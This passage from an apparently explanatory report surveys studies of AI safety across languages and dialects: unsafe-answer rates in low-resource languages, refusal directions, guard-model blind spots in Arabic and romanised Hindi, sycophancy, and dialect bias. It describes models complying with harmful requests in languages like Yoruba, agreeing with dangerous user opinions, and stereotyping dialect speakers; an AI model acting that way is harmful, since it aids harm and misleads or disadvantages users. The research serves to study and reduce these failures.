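Take a model with θ = 0.9, close to the average in the study, and a fairly easy request with β = −2 and α = 1. In English the bracket equals 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, and the model answers safely 94.8% of the time. Suppose another language adds γ = 0.2 for every request and τ = 0.6 for this one, and δ is 0. The bracket falls to 2.1, and the chance of a safe answer falls to 89.1%. That drop is less than six points, but the share of unsafe answers doubles, from 5.2% to 10.9%.

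The same change in language lowers the rate of safe answers more when a request is harder. For the harder request, with β = 0, the model would answer safely 71.1% of the time in English and 52.5% in the other language. A model with δ = 0.8 in that language would show no loss on either request, because its extra safety there would cancel the extra difficulty.

If every request became harder by 0.8 in Bengali, the formula would fit the answers equally well with γ at 0.8 or with every τ at 0.8. To settle this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical method that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the answers give clear evidence for a different value. When they fitted the formula separately to two halves of the data, the two sets of τ values had a correlation of 0.90, so they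 are unlikely to be just noise.

A large τ marks a request that produces more unsafe answers in one language than the other terms can explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Such requests made up 44% of the total in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons tended to have larger τ values than requests about discrimination.

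### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT had done badly in 2023. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

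The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, since most of these configurations are the same few Grok models with different settings. But the reversal does not seem limited to one set of questions. On XSafety, a separate collection of harmful requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, including eight of OpenAI's. Grok also usually understood the other languages. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases, and after they corrected for these, Grok's rate of unsafe answers in English was still six to nine points higher than in any low-resource language.

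Zhang and colleagues do not know why this happens. Perhaps the developers gave helpfulness and safety different weights in training. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't assume that the English result is the best case.

Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, where more requests got a safe answer on some runs and an unsafe one on others. Testing can easily miss these failures. A model that answers a request unsafely one time in ten will pass a single check 90% of the time, and ten checks will still miss the problem about 35% of the time. The safer models tended to have more requests with mixed results, while Grok failed more consistently.

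### Faults in the translated requests

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations that Deng and colleagues used. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% were faulty. In one, a question about starting a car without its key became a question about warming up a car.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, because most of the translations were good, but it mattered much more for the most extreme values. The average τ was 0.58 for badly translated requests and 0.13 for well-translated ones. In the earlier example, a good translation with a τ of 0.13 would have raised the chance of a safe answer from 89.1% to 92.9%.

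Culture may explain some of the rest. The native speakers looked at 30 requests that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions that mean little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Thirty cases are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

The English originals had a problem as well. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using a credit card number. A model that refused that request would have scored as safe, even though it would not have helped a person worried about fraud.

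### Predicting safety in an untested language

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their formula could predict whether answers would be safe in a language they had left out when fitting it. It reached an AUC of 0.875, which means that for a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe answer, it would give the safe one the higher chance of being safe 87.5% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions based on the average rate for each language also scored 0.5.

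The result is useful for choosing what to test first, since a request that causes trouble in nine languages will probably cause trouble in a tenth. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a new language made every request harder by the same amount, the AUC would not change, even if the model had become much less safe. The formula therefore cannot replace a test in the new language. It was also less successful with a new family of models, where it scored 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 from a simple table of past results for each request and language.

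The study provides little evidence about the strongest models, because nearly all the models it names as the safest or least safe in their families are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### When a model does not understand the request

A model that can't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it, and many tests would count this as safe behaviour. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken language that shares much of its vocabulary with English. They wrote 228 of the requests to cover Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and everyday materials.

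Two native speakers of each language scored a sample of 120 answers per model. They recorded whether the model refused, whether its answer was harmful and whether it showed any sign of understanding.

| Model | Refused in English | Harmful in English | Understood in Yoruba | Refused in Yoruba | Harmful in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 13% | 92% | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 18% | 72% | 1% | 41% |
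| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 16% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 60% | 28% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 34% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 13% | 8% | 1% | 1% |

In Yoruba, Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%, yet it would rank as the safest model if judged by harmful answers alone. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request word for word, and Aya 101 produced unrelated stock phrases. GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests, almost never refused, and gave harmful answers to 41%. Only Gemini understood the requests well and refused often.

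Better language skills could therefore make some of these models less safe. Suppose a model understands 10% of harmful requests in Yoruba and gives harmful answers to half of those, so its overall rate of harmful answers is 5%. If its developer improves its Yoruba so that it understands 80% of them, but doesn't improve its refusals, the rate rises to 40%.

The scores for understanding should be treated with some caution. The reviewers scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only 50% of the requests in English, fewer than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused another 47% of the English requests, so they may have scored many of its refusals as requests it had not understood. This would hardly affect the Yoruba results, because five of the six models almost never refused in Yoruba.

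Most models understood Nigerian Pidgin much better, so failures to understand hid less of the harm. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English. Of all the types of request in Pidgin, those for ethnic, religious or gender stereotypes were the most likely to get a harmful answer, at 44% across the six models. Models seldom refused these requests in any of the three languages, which suggests that their training had not covered this kind of harm well even in English.

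### Whether languages share one refusal mechanism

Researchers can also study refusal through a model's internal representations. They average the representations of many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, called the refusal direction, points from harmless towards harmful. If it points the same way in Thai as in English, the model may be using the same mechanism to refuse requests in both languages.

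Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages. Intervening on a direction measured in one language also changed refusals in the others. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found almost no trace of the English refusal direction in four African languages.

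For their study, published in August 2026, Oppong and colleagues built a dataset called LoDNA. It pairs literal translations of harmful requests with versions that native speakers rewrote to fit local life. To measure how much of the English signal survives in another language, they calculated

retained share = (r_en · r_l) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100,

where r_en is the arrow for English, r_l is the arrow for the other language, and the dot means multiplying the two arrows' matching numbers and adding up the results. Real arrows have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the English arrow is (10, 0) and the other is (1, 8), the retained share is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. The second arrow is nearly as long as the first but points in a very different direction. An arrow of (1, 0) would also give 10%, although it points exactly the same way as the English one and is merely shorter.

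The table shows the retained share for the literal translations, measured in one middle layer of each model.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. In half of the twelve cases the share was negative, meaning harmful requests moved the model slightly away from the English refusal direction. Most of the arrows were at close to 90 degrees to the English one, so they differed from it in direction as well as length.

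The rewritten requests gave similar results, so unfamiliar local wording was not the main obstacle. The models also sometimes failed even when they understood the request. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent, correct Swahili and gave the help the person had asked for.

The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and none of the four languages in LoDNA was among the 14 they studied. They also found that models often failed to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English. A possible explanation for both sets of results is that a model has a single refusal mechanism that works in any language once triggered, but harmful requests in Hausa or Twi rarely trigger it.

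Researchers still disagree to some extent about languages with little text. Wang and colleagues found that intervening on the English direction affected the few refusals that remained in Yoruba, which suggests that the shared mechanism plays some part even in a language where it seldom operates. Oppong and colleagues, by contrast, treat their results as evidence against a universal representation of harm in the languages they studied. Their evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tokenizers also split Amharic into many pieces, which may have distorted the directions measured for it. A direct test would apply the same measurement to Thai and Twi in one model.

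Comprehension also complicates the refusal rates. Wang and colleagues counted how often three small models complied with 572 harmful requests.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The 82.9% rate that Wang and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba probably shows that the model rarely refused, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model gave useful help with something harmful. They translated the answers into English and had a classifier decide whether the model had refused or complied, so the classifier may have counted many confused answers as compliance. Anyanwu and colleagues found that the same model understood only 8% of their Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers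 to 11%. The two studies used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between 11% and 82.9%.

The Japanese results are harder to dismiss in this way, since these models are far better at Japanese than at Yoruba. All three models complied more often in Japanese than in Arabic, even though Japanese has far more web text. The two languages were in the same order in ChatGPT's older harmlessness scores.

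### Agreeing with the user

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a false or dangerous opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using 38 languages and 33 topics, from entertainment to drug use.

The models did not write any answers. For each opinion, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model found more likely. The score of a reply y with N tokens, given the user's message x, is the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities:

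S(x, y) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x and the tokens before tᵢ).

If the agreeing reply scores −1.1 and the other −1.4, the case counts as sycophantic. The table shows the share of sycophantic cases in each language group. The five languages in the last group, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the usual post-training data.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
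|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model preferred agreement more often in the last group than in high-resource languages. The increase was about the same for dangerous topics, where agreement could do more harm, as for harmless ones. For Qwen2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral topics.

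Shah and colleagues describe this as active collusion with the user, but random choice could explain some of the results. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, if nothing else made one reply more likely, and several rates in the last column are close to 50%. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could mean that it had lost its preference for the safer reply, rather than gained one for agreeing. Random choice would not explain why some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao, but the agreeing replies might have been more likely there because they used more common words. Asking the models to write their own answers would help settle the question, though native speakers would need to read the answers in these languages.

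Targeted development can keep a model from being more sycophantic in low-resource languages. Sarvam-M, which was developed with Indian languages in mind, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the high-resource group. Its rate of sycophancy was nearly three times as high in the languages outside its focus. Shah and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the model's tokenizer, which splits Indian scripts into fewer pieces, and call the result causal evidence. But Sarvam-M also had more suitable training data, and the study does not separate the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer.

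### Guard models

Many systems also use a guard model, a separate classifier that screens what users send to a chatbot or what it sends back. The guard can block a harmful answer that the main model failed to refuse, but it can also block harmless messages. If developers trained the guard mostly on English too, both models may fail in the same languages.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models and two simpler filters in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that look like hate, such as a remark that quotes an insult to condemn it. Native speakers wrote or checked all the statements. The table shows errors for two of the guard models: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which reportedly covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which covers 17.

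| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Chinese | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models have their lowest rate of wrongly flagged messages in Hindi written in Latin letters. This figure alone would make the people who use it look like the best-treated group, although the models miss far more of the hate aimed at them. PolyGuard catches more hate than Qwen3Guard in every language, but it also flags more than half of the harmless statements.

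Changing the threshold would not solve the problem in the weakest languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how well each model ranks hateful statements above harmless ones, which does not depend on the threshold. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, both models scored between 0.77 and 0.87 in nine languages, but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Individual native speakers reached 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard ranked statements much better than the 0.6-billion-parameter version in the other nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. In Arabic, the larger version missed 63.4% of hateful statements, compared with 49.7% for the smaller one.

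These tests were somewhat unfair to the guard models, which developers built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds competing kinds of safety systems. But the weakness in Arabic and romanised Hindi appeared in guard models from different teams, so it is probably not a fault of one product.

Comparisons of this kind can also show a gap where none exists. Suppose a guard model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester tries 100 cases in each. The expected difference between the best and worst results is 9.2 points from chance alone. With 400 cases per language, it is still 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language that is truly ten points worse, and about 800 for a difference of five points.

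Local data can improve guard models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a guard model trained on 266,000 local and translated requests in nine languages used in Southeast Asia. It stopped 48% more harmful requests than Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta. For most low-resource languages in one study, translating a message into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier. But LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added crudely translated training examples.

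### What developers report

The two multilingual tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card measure knowledge. A high score in Hindi doesn't show how often the model refuses harmful requests in Hindi, or how often it refuses harmless ones.

Independent studies can't yet fill this gap for the strongest models of late 2026. Shah and colleagues needed the exact probabilities of whole replies, which companies do not provide for their closed models, and Oppong and colleagues needed access to the models' internal representations. Zhang and colleagues tested closed models, but mostly the cheaper ones. A hospital that wants to use a leading model in Amharic would have to ask the developer for its Amharic results, including the share of requests that the model understood.

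## Dialects, mixed language, speech and small models

English has more training text than any other language, but models still do worse in some of its dialects. Most of the research concerns African American English, which about 33 million people speak. Its grammar has its own rules. Speakers can leave out the "is" that standard English requires, as in "She fun", and they can use "be" to mark a regular action, so "He be walking to school" means "He usually walks to school".

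A model may not understand a question in Wolof at all, but it usually understands most of a question in African American English, so its failures with the dialect take other forms. It may treat the dialect as standard English with mistakes, associate the writer with a lack of education, or reply in standard English when the writer wanted to keep the dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can correctly accept "He be working" as grammatical but miss the meaning of "be" by explaining the sentence as a relaxed form of standard English.

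### Accuracy in African American English

Zhou, Wan and colleagues tested seven models on 2,850 exam questions from MMLU and 1,333 logic problems. A language model rewrote each question in African American English, following eleven grammatical rules with examples. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the average drop in score across all seven models.

| Questions | GPT-4, standard English | GPT-4, African American English | Points lost by GPT-4 | Average points lost |
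|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in dialect. The researchers measured this with the Flesch reading-ease score, which rises as sentences and words get shorter:

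score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

GPT-4's explanations had an average readability score of 40.5 for standard questions and 48.5 for dialect questions. If sentence length were the same for both, the dialect explanations would have about one fewer syllable in every ten words. Simpler wording may help some readers, but these users had not asked for it. The explanations for dialect questions also contained more tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty.

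Answers to questions in dialect varied more from run to run than answers to questions in standard English. When researchers asked 100 questions ten times each, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time in standard English and 76% of the time in dialect.

Combining several prompt instructions, including a request to answer as an expert teacher and guidance on recognising the dialect, cut GPT-4's gap on MMLU from 10.7 points to 4.8. Some of the remaining gap may come from changes in meaning when the questions were rewritten in dialect. A check that converted them back into standard English found 93.7% equivalence in meaning.

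Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found much smaller overall losses. They rewrote three sets of questions in six varieties of English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies rules from an atlas of English varieties, and tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on them. On the African American English versions, accuracy changed by +0.1 to −3.6 points, depending on the model and question set.

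The study also reports drops of up to 20%, but these count only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the score can only stay the same or fall. Gemma-2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in standard English and 34.2% in African American English, yet it kept only 84.4% of its correct answers. It lost about five correct answers per 100 questions and gained about as many. Gemma was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so any change in wording might have had a similar effect.

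The overall comparison can mislead too, because the researchers compared each variety's score on only the questions the rules changed with the standard-English score on all 11,672. In Chicano English, the rules changed only 6,772 questions, and GPT-4o mini's MMLU score appears to fall by 6.1 points, more than in any other variety. But the model kept 95.2% of its correct answers there, its best result in the six varieties, so the altered questions were probably harder to begin with. This mismatch matters little for African American English, where the rules changed nearly all the questions.

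Pan and colleagues looked closely at three dialect features: "y'all", a dropped form of "to be", and "it" where standard English has "there". On questions where one of these applied, that feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss in performance.

### Whether rule-made dialect is a fair test

Rules let researchers convert thousands of questions cheaply and change one feature at a time. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that results obtained this way understate the problem. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems. Other speakers then checked that the wording sounded natural.

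The average score across the tested models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Performance fell less when the researchers used rules to insert features of the dialect into the standard questions than with the human versions. They attribute the difference to conversational habits that grammatical rules do not capture.

The size of the loss also depended on the task and the prompt. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and about four fifths of that drop came from 240 planning problems, on which its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 66.2% on the dialect versions of the planning problems, and its overall loss shrank to 4.3 points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 2.6 points. 2026 models that reason by default may also lose less than GPT-4o did, but these results are all from late 2024 and don't include them.

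Dialect text generated by rules can also exaggerate the problem. Multi-VALUE is designed to use uncommon features more often than speakers do, to stress-test models, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues say that an earlier rule-based converter often produced text that was hard to understand. Real conversation has fewer dialect features. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 five-turn extracts from recorded interviews with speakers. A linguist looked for five well-known grammatical features and found none in 37 of the extracts.

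A test generated by rules is therefore useful for finding which dialect feature causes an error, but a poor way to estimate how much worse a service is for people who speak the dialect. Tests rewritten by people give a better estimate, although someone rewriting a programming exercise is still not asking their own question.

The risk is greater when developers use the same rules to train a model and to test it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured this with five regional dialects of Korean. Han trained one copy of a model on real dialect text and others on rule-made text, then calculated how much of the improvement the rule-made text had recovered:

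recovery = (score with rule-made text − score before training) ÷ (score with real text − score before training).

One measure counted dialect words from a list and checked whether they belonged to the right region. The score rose from 0.1025 before training to 0.5934 with real text and 0.6879 with rule-made text, so rule-made text recovered 119% of the gain from real text. That figure may overstate the benefit of rule-made text, because the rules could produce every word on the list. A comparison with sentences that people had written put the recovery at 72%.

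Han then removed a fifth of the dialect words from the rules and scored new models only on those words. On a measure of how dialectal the output was, recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, while three measures that did not depend on the word list barely changed. The models had learned the listed words without learning to use the dialect more widely. Han works for a company and did not have people rate the output, but the drop is so large that the problem is hard to dismiss.

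### Correction and replies in another register

A model that continues or edits a text can change the writer's dialect without flagging the change. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this with 17,479 real Twitter posts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each post into standard English. The researchers then split both versions into a beginning and an ending, and compared the probabilities that six open models gave the two endings.

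They used perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard ending after a standard beginning, as one would expect, but also after a beginning in African American English. The preference for the standard ending was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

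Some of this preference may arise because a language model wrote the standard versions, and one model's text tends to be easier for another to predict than a casual post. Results were less uniform when the models instead had to choose between the two endings. After a beginning in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, and Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time. Gemma 3's preference did not hold on a separate set of posts, where it chose the dialect ending only 42.9% of the time.

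Dialect also affected how models classified the posts. The researchers asked the models to label each post's sentiment and kept only cases in which two dialect versions got the same label. In these cases, the standard version got a different label 13% of the time with Gemma 3 and 48% with Llama 3.1 70B. A company that uses such a model to sort complaints could treat the same complaint differently depending on how the customer writes.

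De Timmerman and colleagues studied both recognition and writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at finding the five features with reasoning, with an F1 score of up to 0.91, compared with at most 0.69 without it. F1 combines the share of flagged features that are real with the share of real features that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then gave models the five turns and a summary of what the next speaker would say, and asked them to write the next turn. Each model setting produced 5,000 turns. A classifier found at least one of the features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken. Gemini with reasoning used the dialect least, although it was the best at recognising it.

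The human figure is based on only 100 turns, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The study also had only one annotator, who did not speak the dialect, and it asked models to continue an interview rather than answer a user.

Whether a chatbot should reply in dialect is disputed. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower when the chatbots used more features of the dialect. They also cite a finding that telling a model to match a user's dialect increased stereotyping. Many users may therefore prefer replies in standard English. Changing a text the user wrote in dialect is harder to defend, because it overrides a choice the user has already made.

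*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should at least have the option of a model that writes in their dialect. The researchers trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then tried several ways of getting them to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The models that scored best on dialect benchmarks were not necessarily the ones that wrote the dialect best. The training method that optimised most aggressively for the dialect-feature reward produced the fewest recognisable dialect features. A developer who relies on such a score could make a model's writing less like the dialect.

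### Judging the speaker

Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models matching texts in African American and standard English without mentioning race. The models showed little open prejudice when asked directly about African Americans, but dialect alone affected their judgements of people's character, employability and criminality. Training that had reduced open racism did not remove this prejudice.

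Later research found a similar pattern in German. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) collected 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models were then given both versions as the work of two writers and assigned adjectives such as "educated" or "illiterate" to one of the writers.

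The bias score for this trait is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated" plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated", minus 1. If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five mean "educated", the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, the maximum.

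The models made the same association when they were asked to recommend an action. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of the two writers as job seekers, then sent one to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. In education decisions, GPT-5 Mini had a bias score of 0.91, meaning it followed the stereotype in about 95% of cases.

Mistaking the dialect for bad spelling does not fully explain the models' bias. To test this explanation, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard texts at random. The models were more biased against writers of dialect than against writers of the altered texts on every trait except friendliness.

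Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming the group produced little bias. The two findings need not conflict, since developers train models to avoid open prejudice about race but may never have considered prejudice against Bavarian speakers. In the job-seeker task and others like it, the larger model in a family showed more bias from dialect text in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant.

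The tests forced the models to choose between two writers with almost no information about either. An employer's system would usually have a full application, which might weaken the effect of dialect. But even a much smaller bias could disadvantage many people if the model reads thousands of applications.

### Mixed and romanised writing

Many people normally mix languages, as in some of the Kenyan YouTube comments described earlier, or write their language in Latin letters. A test that treats such writing as an error, or "cleans" it first, leaves out much of ordinary use.

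Romanised writing is difficult for language models partly because it often has no fixed spelling. The Hindi for "no" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". If every word in a ten-word message had three common spellings, people could write the same message in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. Most of these versions would never appear in the training data, even if every word appeared there in some form. The tokenizer may also split each spelling into different fragments.

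Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models missed far more hate in romanised Hindi than in English. They did not test the same statements in Hindi's usual script, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the Latin letters and how much from Hindi.

Mixing languages can change what a word means. An English word in a mostly Swahili message, for example, may have a local meaning that differs from its usual English one. A model that handles each language well separately can therefore still misunderstand text that mixes them, and averaging its English and Swahili scores would not reveal this.

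Converting a message to standard spelling before it reaches the model might help, but the conversion can introduce errors, especially when one model handles many languages, as the lexical normalisation study mentioned earlier found. It also removes clues about tone and identity, much as silently correcting African American English does.

### How speech errors reach the answer

In many voice assistants, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a language model then responds to the text. The language model receives only the text, so it responds to the recogniser's mistakes as if the person had said them.

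Researchers measure recognition by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N,

where S is the number of words that the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. Suppose a parent says, "My daughter weighs fifteen kilos, how much paracetamol?" and the recogniser writes "fifty". One word in eight is wrong, a rate of 12.5%, but a dose calculated from the child's weight would be more than three times too high.

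A language model can correct some mistakes from context. For example, it may recognise a misspelled medicine because little else would make sense. But it cannot correct "fifty" to "fifteen" unless the person also gave the child's age. The error rate counts both mistakes equally.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems in the United States. If a question's meaning depended on three words and errors were independent, a system would get all three right 27% of the time for Black speakers and 53% of the time for white speakers. Errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide. The systems tested are also several generations old, so their error rates do not describe those of systems in 2026.

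Newer speech models can skip the written transcript. An encoder converts sound into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network passes these to the language model. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) built such systems and tested them on translating sentences in 20 Japanese dialects into English, from either text or speech. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and divided the dialect score by the standard Japanese score.

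The table shows this ratio for the two sets of sentences that speakers read in their own dialects. A ratio of 100% would mean dialect caused no loss.

| Language model | Set 1, text | Set 1, speech | Set 2, text | Set 2, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 64.0% |
| LLM-jp 7.2B | 85.7% | 77.7% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| Sarashina 3B | 84.0% | 75.7% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Swallow 8B | 84.5% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

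Dialect caused a larger relative loss in speech than in text in seven of the eight comparisons. A second measure, designed to compare meaning, showed the same pattern but smaller losses, with ratios of 88% to 93% for speech and 90% to 96% for text. Text results correlated strongly with speech results, at 0.85 on BLEU and 0.91 on the other measure, so a team without dialect recordings could get some indication of speech performance from written examples.

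The extra loss in speech is hard to interpret because of how the recordings were made. People read the dialect sentences aloud, but a computer voice produced the standard ones because the collection had no human recordings of them. Computer speech is usually clear and regular, which may have raised the standard score and made the dialect gap look larger. Mizumoto and colleagues found that training on dialect recordings and further training of the speech encoder each reduced the gap, so at least part of it comes from what the models had learned.

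Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes mSTEB, a benchmark that tests models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Audio on speech and text. The models performed much worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, especially in languages spoken in Africa, the Americas and Oceania.

Even when a system interprets a question correctly, its spoken answer can be hard to follow. OpenBibleTTS, another Mila benchmark, compares computer voices in 37 under-represented languages. Listeners preferred Google's Gemini voice in most of the languages they evaluated, but models built for a single language were the most intelligible. Listener preference is therefore not enough to show that people will understand a spoken instruction.

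### Small and compressed models

Phones and offline clinic computers often need models that use little memory. Developers can train a model with fewer parameters or compress a larger one. The most common compression method is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely.

Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. With 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 4 gigabytes, but each parameter can have only 16 different values. A quantisation program takes the parameters in small groups and chooses a scale, s, for each group. It divides every parameter, w, by the scale and stores the nearest whole number, q, from −8 to 7:

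q = round(w ÷ s).

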